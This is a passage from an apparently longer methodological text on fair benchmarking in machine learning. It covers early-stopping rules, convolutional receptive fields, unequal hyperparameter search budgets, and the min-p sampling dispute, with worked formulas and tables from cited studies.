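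Monitoring the reported metric does not always solve the problem. Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50 on two image datasets. They ran every network to its epoch cap, recorded the scores at each epoch, and then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. Choosing the best checkpoint from the complete run by the reported metric often lost no more test performance than choosing it by a validation loss, but using the metric could lose more when it also decided when to stop.

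A likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. It can stay flat for many epochs while the loss still falls, and the rule counts each flat epoch as a failure. The patience was also very short for the tabular networks, which had a cap of 20,000 epochs, so a longer patience might have reduced the losses. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with the reported metric and ending the run with a generous patience or a fixed number of epochs.

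#### The validation set

Early stopping needs validation data, which a team usually takes from the training data. The smaller training set probably lowered the neural networks' scores in Beskorovainyi's product-name study. A linear model fitted by a direct formula can train on all the data.

Prechelt recommends in *Early Stopping* that researchers first find a suitable stopping time, then retrain from scratch on the training and validation data together. Prechelt's experiments used 50% of the examples for training and 25% for validation, so retraining would have given each network 50% more examples. Researchers who retrain this way have to choose between keeping the same number of epochs and keeping the same number of weight updates. With a fixed batch size, 40 epochs on 1,000 examples give the same number of updates as about 27 epochs on 1,500.

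A small validation set may also be unable to rank checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good but disagree on d of the n validation examples, with one right and the other wrong each time. The difference between their accuracies then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of:

**Chance difference = √d ÷ n**

Apicella and colleagues' study includes a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. It sets aside a tenth of the records for testing and 15% of the rest for validation, which gives 135 validation examples. If two checkpoints disagree on 14 of them, chance alone typically makes their validation accuracies differ by about 2.8 points. With 10,000 validation examples and 1,000 disagreements, the difference is about 0.3 points. A poor choice of checkpoint does little harm when a model's test score changes smoothly, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same, but a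 model whose score swings from epoch to epoch may end up with one of its worse checkpoints.

#### Last weights, best weights and test data

Some teams skip step 5 and keep the weights from the last epoch. In the invented curve, the last weights under patience 10 score 78.4, which is 0.9 below the best. A longer patience can lower the last score further, because the run always continues P checks past its best point. If a table compares one model's best weights with another's last weights, part of the gap between the models comes from this difference. Two of Angelakis's medical image classifiers swapped ranks depending on which weights the study used, even though it applied the same rule to both.

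The most serious fault is using test data to decide when to stop training. This is tuning on the test set, also called leakage, because each epoch is another configuration to choose from.

Apicella and colleagues' yardstick for a stopping rule also gives the size of the advantage:

**Gap = (best test score at any epoch − test score of the selected checkpoint) ÷ best test score at any epoch**

They used the best test score only to measure how far each rule's score fell below it. A team that stops on test data reports that best score. If its proposed model has a best test score of 82.0 and a validation-selected score of 80.4, stopping on test data adds 1.6 points. If the baselines were selected on validation data, the reported gain is 1.6 points too large.

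The validation score of the selected checkpoint is too high for a similar reason, since the rule chose that checkpoint for its high score. *path_boost* (2026), a paper on a software package for gradient boosting (which builds a model from many small decision trees), warns users not to report this score as the final result.

### What a longer wait buys

Prechelt's 1998 study is still a useful measurement of how much the stopping rule matters. It compared 14 rules on 12 problems in 1,296 training runs. Each rule kept the weights with the lowest validation error. Prechelt applied all 14 rules to every run, so differences between runs did not affect the comparison.

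One family of rules stops when the validation error has risen at several successive checks, five epochs apart. This table gives training time and test error relative to a rule that stops once the validation error is more than 2% above its lowest value:

| Successive rises before stopping | Relative training time | Relative test error | Runs in which the rule found the lowest validation error of any rule |
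|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.003 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| 6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| 8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Waiting for four rises in validation error instead of two doubled the training time and lowered the test error by 2.6%. Waiting for eight doubled the time again and lowered the error by another 0.9%. Across all the rules, Prechelt found that about four times as much training lowered test error by roughly 4%, and he recommends a fast rule unless that improvement is worth the extra time.

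The advice suits someone who needs one working network but is less suitable for comparing two models, because a reported gain may be only 3 or 4%. If a baseline stopped after two rises and the proposed model after eight, the difference in stopping rules alone could lower the proposed model's error by 3.5% on average. Prechelt's networks had at most 32 hidden units and the datasets at most 7,200 examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to modern networks.

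A rule that counts successive falls in accuracy also differs from patience. In the invented curve, patience 3 stops the run at check 7, but a rule that waits for three successive falls would let it continue, because check 6 was slightly better than check 5. The phrase "stopped after three bad checks" could describe either rule.

### Fixed epochs against early stopping

Training every model for the same number of epochs avoids these choices but has its own bias. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compares ways to predict how well a network will do on new data, and found that the choice of stopping criterion could completely change the conclusions. With equal epochs, networks that learned faster fitted the training data more closely, so the study stopped each network when its training loss reached a set level. This needs no validation data but doesn't protect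 against overfitting.

*A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) compares models that predict when a patient will die of a particular cause, given that another cause may come first. The benchmark trains its two neural models, DeSurv and DeepHit, for 300 epochs. To check this fixed length, Sierra and colleagues also let training stop early during the hyperparameter search on one dataset of 1,936 breast cancer patients, with patience 20 on validation loss.

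The table includes Cox regression, a standard statistical model from 1972. The integrated Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted risks over time, so lower is better. The concordance index measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so higher is better.

| Model | Training | Integrated Brier score | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | no epochs | 0.155 | 0.653 |
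| DeSurv | 300 epochs | 0.152 | 0.679 |
| DeSurv | early stopping | 0.184 | 0.651 |
| DeepHit | 300 epochs | 0.156 | 0.626 |
| DeepHit | early stopping | 0.163 | 0.669 |

Training for a fixed 300 epochs gave better results than early stopping on nearly every measure, including several not shown here. The exception is DeepHit's concordance index, which rose from 0.626 to 0.669 with early stopping. The stopping rule also changes the ranking of the models. DeSurv beats DeepHit on both scores and also beats Cox regression when trained for 300 epochs, but it falls behind both of them on both scores with early stopping.

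Sierra and colleagues meant to choose all hyperparameters by the Brier score, but they suggest that early stopping made the search favour hyperparameters that did well on each model's own loss. DeepHit's loss contains a term that rewards correct ranking, much like the concordance index. Another of their experiments supports this explanation: when they kept 300 epochs but chose DeepHit's hyperparameters by its own loss, its concordance index rose to 0.684 and its Brier score worsened to 0.165.

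The evidence against early stopping is weaker than it looks from the averages. DeSurv's average Brier score with early stopping is 0.184, but its median over the five test folds is 0.156, against 0.152 for the fixed length. One or two bad folds therefore produced most of the gap. Also, the 300-epoch value comes from the paper that introduced DeSurv, so it may suit DeSurv better than DeepHit.

### Four recipes and a preregistered choice

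In the breast-tissue study by Hernandez and colleagues, by contrast, early stopping beat fixed training lengths. Before any other analysis, they compared four training recipes under a preregistered rule. They would choose the recipe with the lowest ranked probability score on the validation set, or the simplest if several were within 0.005. This score measures the error of the predicted probabilities across seven ordered subtypes. They did not use test results to choose.

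| Recipe | Validation score | Median selected epoch (range) | Test score | Test AUC, atypical slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on validation loss | 0.074 | 2 (0–5) | 0.090 | 0.79 |
| Stop on validation AUC | 0.087 | 9 (0–25) | 0.099 | 0.77 |
| Fixed, 20 epochs | 0.103 | 19 | 0.108 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, 40 epochs | 0.115 | 39 | 0.119 | 0.77 |

Epochs count from zero, and each median covers 15 training runs. Stopping on loss selected a model after about three epochs, and stopping on AUC after about ten. Longer training made the predicted probabilities much worse, with a test score of 0.119 after 40 epochs compared with 0.090 for the chosen recipe (lower is better). AUC changed by at most 0.03, because a model can become overconfident and still rank the slides almost as well.

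Stopping on AUC probably gave a wide range of epochs because the validation set was small. Hernandez and colleagues held out a seventh of the patients in each training fold, or about 60 slides. Roughly ten of these would be atypical, so a few slides could change which epoch had the best AUC.

They then repeated one set of their experiments with the second-best recipe, which stopped on AUC. These experiments tested seven hypotheses about how the classifier responds to edited slides, each with four pretrained image models. A hypothesis counted as supported if it held for at least three of the four. The number of models supporting each hypothesis was the same under both recipes for six hypotheses and fell from four to three for the seventh, which still passed. Two hypotheses failed under both recipes. The stopping rule greatly changed the selected epoch but none of these conclusions, and including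 the check in the paper gives readers more reason to trust them.

### A rule stated in full

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPhone*, give a complete rule. Their benchmark compares 29 models that predict people's moods from phone and wristband data, and they trained all the neural networks in the same way:

| Part of the rule | EmoPhone |
|---|---|
| Epoch cap | 50 |
| Monitored score | AUC on the validation set |
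| Patience | 20 epochs in a row without improvement |
| Minimum improvement | more than 0.0001 |
| Weights used for testing | those with the best validation AUC |
| Equivalent for tree-based models | 20 boosting rounds without improvement, on the same validation data |

The monitored score, AUC, is also the main score the paper reports. The patience is 40% of the epoch cap, which gives a noisy curve time to recover. No network can stop before epoch 21. If a network's best epoch comes after epoch 30, the cap ends the run before the patience runs out, so the result may still depend on the cap.

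Using 20 for both kinds of model does not give them equal training, because a boosting round adds one small tree, whereas an epoch updates a network's weights many times. The minimum improvement is also tiny for this task, where most AUCs are between 0.52 and 0.63 and guessing scores 0.5. It excludes little more than ties, so chance fluctuations can reset the count and lengthen a run. Longer runs use more computing time but are less likely to cut off a model that learns slowly. A reader would also need the best and last epoch of every run to see how often the cap ended training. Sharma lists these for all ten runs of the brain-tumour study.

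## Kernel size and receptive field of convolutional baselines

A baseline can receive the whole input and train until it converges but still score low because of how its layers are set up. In a convolutional network, small kernels may prevent any single output from combining information more than a few steps apart.

### The receptive-field formula

In a one-dimensional convolution, a filter of kernel size k multiplies k neighbouring values by k learned weights at each position and adds the results. A two-dimensional convolution does the same with a k × k square of pixels in an image.

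Stacked layers reach further than single ones, because the second layer combines outputs that already cover several steps. Two other settings also extend the reach. Dilation is the spacing between the inputs a filter combines, so a filter with dilation 2 takes every second value. Stride is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the receptive field from these settings:

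**Receptive field = 1 + sum over layers of (kernel size − 1) × dilation × product of the strides of all earlier layers**

For images, the formula applies to height and width separately. These are some results for three-layer networks:

| Layers | Calculation | Receptive field | Share of a 96-step input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels 3, 3, 3 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 7 | 7% |
| Kernels 8, 5, 3 | 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 | 14 | 15% |
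| Kernels 3, 3, 3 with dilations 1, 2, 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 | 15 | 16% |
| Kernels 3, 3, 3 with stride 2 in each layer | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 | 15 | 16% |

The fully convolutional network (FCN), a common baseline for classifying time series since 2017, uses kernels of sizes 8, 5 and 3. Covering a 96-step input with undilated kernels of size 3 would take 48 layers, but six are enough if the dilation doubles from layer to layer.

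Image classifiers usually have large enough receptive fields because they use strides. ResNet-50 consists mainly of filters no wider than 3 pixels, but Araujo and colleagues calculate that its receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel input image.

Baselines for sequences can fall well short of that. *MambaPD* (2026) proposes a state-space model, which carries a running summary along the sequence, to detect Parkinson's disease from brain recordings. One of its baselines is a dilated convolutional network with kernel size 3 and six blocks of two layers each. The network's receptive field is 253 steps, about a quarter of the 1,024-step input. Two more blocks would have raised it to 1,021.

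### What a short receptive field costs

Suppose a time series contains two identical spikes, and its class depends on whether they are 20 or 40 steps apart. In an FCN with a receptive field of 14, no output of the last convolutional layer can depend on both spikes. The network then averages each filter's outputs over all positions, and the average is the same for both classes unless a spike is near the edge. The FCN therefore can't distinguish the classes, while a transformer that compares every step with every other could learn to.

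A higher sampling rate can cause the same failure. A gap of 10 steps fits inside the FCN's receptive field, but if the sensor records twice as often, the gap becomes 20 steps and no longer fits. A baseline with unchanged kernels then does worse, even though its input contains more detail.

A formula from Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, shows how the loss grows with the length of the input. The task is to give each position in a sequence one of two labels, using weak, noisy evidence at every position. If neighbouring positions share a label, the best possible accuracy for a model that reads R positions is:

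**Accuracy = Φ(√R × δ ÷ 2)**

Here δ is the strength of the evidence at one position, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With δ = 0.08, a model that reads 9 positions can reach 54.8%. The table assumes one label for the whole sequence:

| Sequence length | 9 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads 9 positions | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Model that reads the whole sequence | 54.8% | 65.5% | 89.7% |

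The gap grows from nothing to 35 points although neither model's design has changed.

However, a network can receive information from outside its calculated receptive field. Tian trained a network with a receptive field of 9 on sequences of 4,096 positions whose labels rarely switched. It reached 96.7%, close to the 97.6% that perfect use of the whole sequence would give. The extra information came through the normalisation layers, which rescaled intermediate values by their mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence. Every position therefore received a summary of all the others.

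Batch normalisation, another common type, uses stored constants at test time and does not pass on this information, so two convolutional baselines with the same kernels can differ greatly in how much context they use. The summary is less useful when labels switch often.

The formula can also overstate a network's reach. With three layers of kernel 3, the middle input step can influence an output through seven paths, but each of the two outermost steps has only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape, so the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the calculated one. A baseline whose receptive field just matches the input length may therefore make little use of the ends of the input.

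### Measured effects of kernel size

Seidakhmetov (2020), in *Question Type Classification Methods Comparison*, trained convolutional networks to sort short questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place. The networks applied filters of different widths in parallel, where a filter of width 3 covers three words.

| Filter widths | Accuracy on an internal test set |
|---|---|
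| 2 | 85.8% |
| 2, 3 | 87.2% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 87.6% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 88.8% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 88.8% |

The total gain is 3.0 points, or 15 of the 500 test questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the individual steps could be due to chance, although the overall rise is more convincing. Seidakhmetov suggests that the gains level off because the questions are short.

On a separate official test set, the network with all five widths scored 90.7% and the best LSTM 88.3%. If a network with width 2 alone lost the same 3.0 points there, it would score 87.7%, below the LSTM. A paper proposing the LSTM could then report a gain over a convolutional baseline that, with wider filters, would have scored higher than the LSTM.

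Wider kernels do not help every task. dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, trained 160 versions of U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, to trace blood vessels in microscope images of mouse brains and photographs of human retinas. They gave each layer a kernel size of 1, 3, 5 or 7 and varied the dilation and downsampling. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true vessels, rose with average kernel size up to about 3 and then levelled off. The effective receptive field also stopped growing, at around 20 pixels.

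They then cut the images into patches and trained on patches of different sizes, which limits the context directly. On the microscope images, patches of 32 × 32 pixels were enough for the best score. On the retinal photographs, the score kept improving as the patches grew, possibly because a retina has a fixed overall layout. A kernel size of 3 is therefore a fair default for the microscope images, but this is less clear for the retinal photographs.

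### A larger kernel also makes a larger model

A standard one-dimensional convolutional layer with kernel size k, C input channels and C output channels has k × C² weights, ignoring biases. With 128 channels, raising k from 3 to 9 increases the number of weights from 49,152 to 147,456. The computation also triples, because the layer applies every weight at every position. If accuracy improves, the cause could be the larger receptive field or the larger model.

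A researcher can hold the number of weights constant by reducing the channels from 128 to 74, but the layer then computes fewer features. The other ways to extend the receptive field have side effects too:

| Change | Weights | Computation | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger kernel, same channels | more | more | larger model |
| Larger kernel, fewer channels | same | about the same | fewer features per layer |
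| Larger dilation | same | same | each filter skips inputs |
| Larger stride | same | less | coarser output |
| More layers | more | more | deeper network |

No single control can hold everything fixed, so a careful study uses more than one. Tang, Long and colleagues (2020) proposed OS-CNN in *Rethinking 1D-CNN for time series classification*. Its kernels together cover every receptive field from one step to half the length of the series. To check whether OS-CNN beat the FCN only because of its longer receptive field, they enlarged the FCN's receptive field from 10 to 200 steps in two ways. One version kept the number of channels, so the model grew, and the other kept the model size, so the channels shrank. OS-CNN had a better average rank over 85 datasets than both versions at every receptive field.

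The two controls rule out the simplest explanations for OS-CNN's lead, but they don't show that it would beat an FCN tuned separately for each dataset, because each FCN version in the comparison uses one receptive field for all 85 datasets. Tang and colleagues write that the best scale usually varies between datasets. An FCN with a 20-step field on some datasets and a 150-step field on others might have ranked higher than any version they tested.

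In the vessel study, dos Santos Silva and Comin used dilation as their second control. Larger kernels widen the receptive field but also add weights, so either change could have caused the improvement up to an average kernel size of 3. Dilation widens the receptive field without adding weights, and it brought no gain, with a slight loss on the retinal photographs. This supports their conclusion that the standard U-Net's receptive field was already large enough, although the dilated filters may also have missed thin vessels because of their gaps.

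Another option is to hold the amount of computation constant. *Efficient Differentiable Neural Architecture Search with Meta Kernels* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) searches automatically for the kernel sizes of an image classifier and penalises any design whose number of operations differs from a target by more than 10%. Every candidate then needs about the same amount of computation, but the number of filters can still change along with the kernel sizes.

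The confound is much smaller in networks with depthwise convolutions, where each filter is applied to a single channel and a separate layer with kernel size 1 mixes the channels. With 128 channels, raising the depthwise kernel size from 3 to 9 adds less than 5% to the two layers' combined weights. A team that uses such a baseline has little reason not to tune its kernel size.

### Tuned convolutional networks against newer designs

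Recent studies comparing convolutional networks that have larger receptive fields against transformers and state-space models have had mixed results. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) argues that researchers had not systematically compared convolutional networks with newer DNA models. Its own network, ConvNova, uses dilation to enlarge its receptive field and clearly beat HyenaDNA, a model designed for long DNA sequences, at finding genes. ConvNova's scores on most tasks rose as its receptive field grew. Enlarging the field by downsampling instead severely lowered performance, so a convolutional baseline with a large receptive field can still perform poorly. However, ConvNova was the proposed model and probably received more attention than its rivals.

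*MambaSL* (Jung and Kim, 2026) proposes a state-space model for classifying time series and compares it with 20 retuned baselines on 30 datasets. One of these baselines is ModernTCN, a convolutional network with large kernels, for which Jung and Kim tried only kernel sizes 9 and 13.

ModernTCN's kernel sizes are measured in patches of the series, not single steps, so that range is wider than it looks. Jung and Kim varied the patch length from 2.5% to 25% of the series, with each patch overlapping half of the next. By the receptive-field formula, one layer with kernel size 13 then covers seven patch lengths, which is 17.5% of the series with the shortest patches and all of it with patches of 15% or more. Because the search included settings that cover the whole series, a short receptive field is unlikely to explain why ModernTCN averaged 76.9% accuracy and the proposed model 79.8%.

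Jung and Kim also scaled the kernel of their own model's first layer to 2% of the series length, with a minimum of 3, so a series of 1,751 steps gets a kernel of 35 steps. With the kernel fixed at 3, average accuracy was slightly higher over all 30 datasets (80.2% against 79.8%) but lower on the ten that most papers use (77.4% against 78.8%). They attribute the higher overall average to two datasets with only 15 test examples each. A short kernel may do less harm in this model because its running summary already carries information from earlier steps.

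*BaRISTA* (2025), a model of recordings from inside the human brain, shows that receptive field is only part of what makes a good encoder. A stack of dilated convolutions outperformed both a single convolutional layer with the same kernel size of 3, which covers only three steps, and a linear layer that covered the entire segment. The advantage over the single convolution could thus come from the extra layers as well as from the longer receptive field.

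### A forecasting model with kernels from 30 to 160

*STeP-TS* (Raum, Hoffmann and Bödecker, 2026) proposes a forecasting model with a single layer of eight parallel convolutions. Their kernels range from 30 to 160 steps on every dataset except Traffic, where they range from 3 to 10. On the Weather data, which is sampled every ten minutes, the longest kernel covers almost 27 hours, more than a full day.

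Raum and colleagues list these sizes as fixed settings. Their automatic search covered the learning rate, the number of forecasting heads, a scaling factor and the look-back window. They ran 8 to 30 trials per horizon and scored them on validation data. The separate range for Traffic suggests that, outside that search, they adapted the kernels to the data.

The paper states no kernel range for the baselines. In the comparison of accuracy and efficiency on Weather, the baselines use their published configurations, except PatchTST, which uses default settings. ModernTCN is the baseline most similar to the proposed model because both are convolutional. Averaged over four horizons, the proposed model's error is 3.6% lower than ModernTCN's on Weather (0.216 against 0.224), but ModernTCN has the lower error on five of the seven datasets. It is unclear whether the proposed model would still lead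 on Weather if ModernTCN's kernel size were tuned.

The paper's main claim is about efficiency, and it also depends on how the baseline is set up. On Weather at a horizon of 336, the proposed model has about a tenth of ModernTCN's weights and needs about 1/27 of the computation. Searching for a smaller ModernTCN with similar accuracy might have narrowed that gap, just as searching for better kernels might have lowered ModernTCN's error. The exact set of kernels seems to matter less for the proposed model. When Raum and colleagues removed three of its eight convolutions on average during training, its error rose by only 0.03%.

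## Unequal search effort

Teams often try more combinations of input length, epoch cap, early-stopping patience and kernel size for their own model than for the baselines. If a team tries 50 configurations of its own network and 5 of the baseline, its network will probably score higher even when the two designs are equally good, because the best of 50 scores tends to be higher than the best of 5.

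### The expected best of n trials

A trial is one training run with one configuration. Suppose a team draws n configurations at random from a search space. The best of the n scores is v or lower only if every one of them is, which has the probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of a single trial. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this fact to estimate how good the best result of a search should be:

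**Expected best of n = sum over observed scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]**

P(V ≤ v) is the share of the team's finished trials that scored v or lower, and the bracket is the probability that the best score in n trials equals v. The calculation reuses trials the team has already run.

Suppose four trials scored 78, 80, 81 and 83. For n = 1, the formula gives their average, 80.5. For n = 2, the brackets are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 81.5. For n = 4, the expected best is 82.3, below the actual best of 83, because the formula is based on drawing from the four scores with replacement, which can miss the highest one. The estimate is therefore more useful when n is well below the number of trials run.

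For scores that can take any value, an integral replaces the sum, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result takes a simple form:

**Expected best of n = average score + m(n) × standard deviation**

The multiplier m(n) depends only on the number of trials. The last row of this table assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 points:

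| Trials, n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier m(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Expected gain over a single trial (points) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The best of 50 trials scores about 0.9 points higher than a single trial and about 0.4 higher than the best of 5. A paper that ran 50 trials for its new design and 5 for an equally good baseline could therefore report a gain of about 0.4 points. Each further trial adds less than the one before, so 10 more trials for the baseline would close about half the gap, while 50 more for the proposed model would add only 0.1 points.

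### Luck and better settings

Part of the gain from a longer search comes from finding configurations that are really better, and part comes from finding ones that only happen to suit the validation examples. The search uses only the validation score, which can't distinguish the two.

If both parts follow normal distributions, the share of the gain that survives on fresh data is:

**Share that carries over = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of validation luck)**

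Suppose the 0.4-point spread combines a standard deviation of 0.32 in true quality with one of 0.24 in luck. The variances are 0.1024 and 0.0576, so true quality accounts for 64% of the total variance, and 64% of the gain carries over to new test data. Of the 0.9 points that 50 trials add, about 0.58 remain. The lead over a baseline with 5 trials falls from 0.43 to about 0.28. If every configuration were equally good, the whole gain would be luck and none of it would remain.

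The remaining gain is still not evidence for the new design. The proposed model does work better with its well-chosen settings, but the baseline would also have improved with a longer search. A lucky seed may produce a network that does slightly better even on new data, but the advantage disappears when someone retrains it with another seed.

A paper that selects configurations by test score reports both parts as performance. In the example, the proposed model would lead the equally good baseline by the full 0.43 points. Even with 50 trials for each model, it would lead by 0.32 if the team chose the proposed model's configuration by test score and the baseline's by validation score. As with look-back windows chosen by test error, the luck roughly cancels only if every model has the same number of trials and the same selection rule.

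### Rankings that change with the budget

Even when two models get the same number of trials, which one does better can depend on that number. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small CNN on film-review sentences with five sentiment grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the CNN had the higher one with more. The CNN's best configuration reached 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression's scores varied less between configurations, so a short search was enough for it.

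Dodge and colleagues then tested a published finding about ELMo, a pretrained language model whose outputs other networks can use as input. The earlier paper had concluded that freezing ELMo's weights works better than fine-tuning them. They got the same result with a search budget of roughly six hours to a day. With ten days, fine-tuning was better, and with less than two hours, simpler word vectors beat both.

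The method can also estimate how much searching went into a published score. For four models in a paper on science questions, matching the reported accuracy in expectation took between 2 random trials, for a word-overlap baseline, and 20, for the proposed model. With a large search budget, every model scored well above its published result. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, matching the original paper took 55 trials and about 18 days of GPU time. These estimates depend on the search ranges, which Dodge and colleagues had to choose because the papers did not give them. The original teams may also have needed fewer runs because they knew their models well.

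A comparison with unequal budgets is still valid when the model with fewer trials wins, since more trials could only widen its lead. If the model with more trials wins, the cause may be the design, the budget or both. Dodge and colleagues give the example of the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 trials. If a new language model with a smaller budget beats that LSTM, it can be considered better, but if it loses, the result doesn't show which design is better.

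### Seven recommenders, each a possible winner

*Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (2023) examines an extreme case of unequal search effort. Shehzad and Jannach ran each of seven neural recommenders with and without tuned settings on three datasets: film ratings, digital music ratings, and trust links between members of a review site.

For the untuned runs, they picked values arbitrarily by hand from each hyperparameter's range. For the tuned runs, an automatic search tried 10 to 50 configurations per model, with fewer for the models that were expensive to train. The score is NDCG@10, which rewards a recommender for placing relevant items near the top of a ten-item list. A perfect list scores 1, and each figure averages five splits of the data:

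| Dataset | Best tuned neural model | Worst tuned neural model | Best untuned neural model | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
| Digital music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Trust links | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. Researchers could therefore have tuned any one of the seven models, left the other six untuned and reported a win for it on all three datasets. On the film data, NGCF was the worst of the tuned models and scored a third as high as the best, but it would still have beaten the best of the six untuned models by about 40%.

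A reader might have noticed the problem from the last column, which shows the scores of a method that recommends the most popular items to everyone. This method beat every untuned network on every dataset, and it also beat some tuned ones. EASE, the linear model that also did best in HuggingBench, would have come first on all three datasets, with scores of 0.343, 0.086 and 0.164. It has one hyperparameter that matters, and even with a random value for it, EASE would have ranked about in the middle of the tuned models.

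Arbitrary values are an extreme form of neglected tuning. Shehzad and Jannach justify them by arguing that baselines inherit their settings partly by chance. But inherited settings usually come from some earlier tuning, so a typical neglected baseline probably does better than these did. Shehzad and Jannach also say that other search ranges or longer searches might change the ranking of the tuned models. The experiment shows that weak tuning can make any of the compared models win, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

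Their reading of 21 recommender papers from 2022 helps explain why readers rarely find out. Only two papers gave the search ranges and chosen values for every model and dataset. One fixed the embedding size (the number of values representing each user or item) across all models "for fair comparison", although the best size differs between models. Berling and Svahn (2025) still describe tuning in the field as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

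### The dispute over min-p sampling

Search effort also matters for methods that involve no training. A language model gives every next token a probability, and a sampler picks one. Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly, so unlikely tokens are picked more often. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 80% and the fraction is 0.1, the cut-off is 8%.

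Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gives better and more varied text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. These are their accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the model Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
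| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

At a temperature of 1.5, min-p leads by almost 18 points. But both samplers do best at 0.7, where the difference is within the margin of error, so a user who can choose the temperature would see no gain in accuracy here.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, repeated the GSM8K test with equal search effort. They used 18 language models, 31 temperatures and six values of each sampler's own setting. For each sampler and every N from 1 to 100, they drew N configurations at random, kept the best score, and averaged it over 150 repeats. This average estimates the same quantity as Dodge and colleagues' formula. They found that min-p did not outperform the other samplers. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) adds that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p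 was better for the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied it from the min-p team's own public notebook. They reran the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on two versions of Google's Gemma 2.

In another test, where a language model judged creative writing, the min-p team tried about twice as many configurations for min-p as for top-p and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. If scores are normally distributed, going from 10 to 20 trials adds 0.3 standard deviations to the expected best score, and going from 2 to 20 adds 1.3. The original table also gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07%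 instead of 50.43%). The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p, which cuts min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6.

A poor baseline setting affected the human ratings too. For its low-diversity condition, the original study ran top-p with p = 0.1, which often leaves only the most likely token to sample. Readers rated the diversity of these stories at about 2 out of 10. The published significance test pooled this condition with the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues left it out and corrected for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in one of 12 comparisons. The min-p team then ran a new study with p = 0.9 and 0.95, and the two groups disagree about what it shows.

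In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures on the grounds that users commonly choose a temperature first. They say they took most settings from published recommendations, and they cite independent tests that support their results. They also tested 20 configurations each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K, though with only one model, and measured accuracy and the diversity of the correct answers. Min-p usually did better on the two measures combined.

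Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to hold fixed. Min-p is much better at temperatures where top-p breaks down, but the evidence that it raises the best achievable accuracy is weak. Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep measured only accuracy on one benchmark, so it doesn't test the claim about diversity. They write that more research is needed before concluding that all samplers perform equally well after equal tuning. The student who started the reanalysis felt, after three months of trying to improve on min-p, that selective reporting could make any sampler look best.

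### New optimizers and AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW is the standard optimizer for pretraining language models, and its results depend on settings such as the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Testing each combination of settings takes a pretraining run. Few teams have the compute for 50 full-size runs, so most search on smaller models or shorter runs and then use the settings they find at full size. A team has to search for a new optimizer's settings because nobody has published good ones, but it can easily copy AdamW's from an earlier project with a different model.

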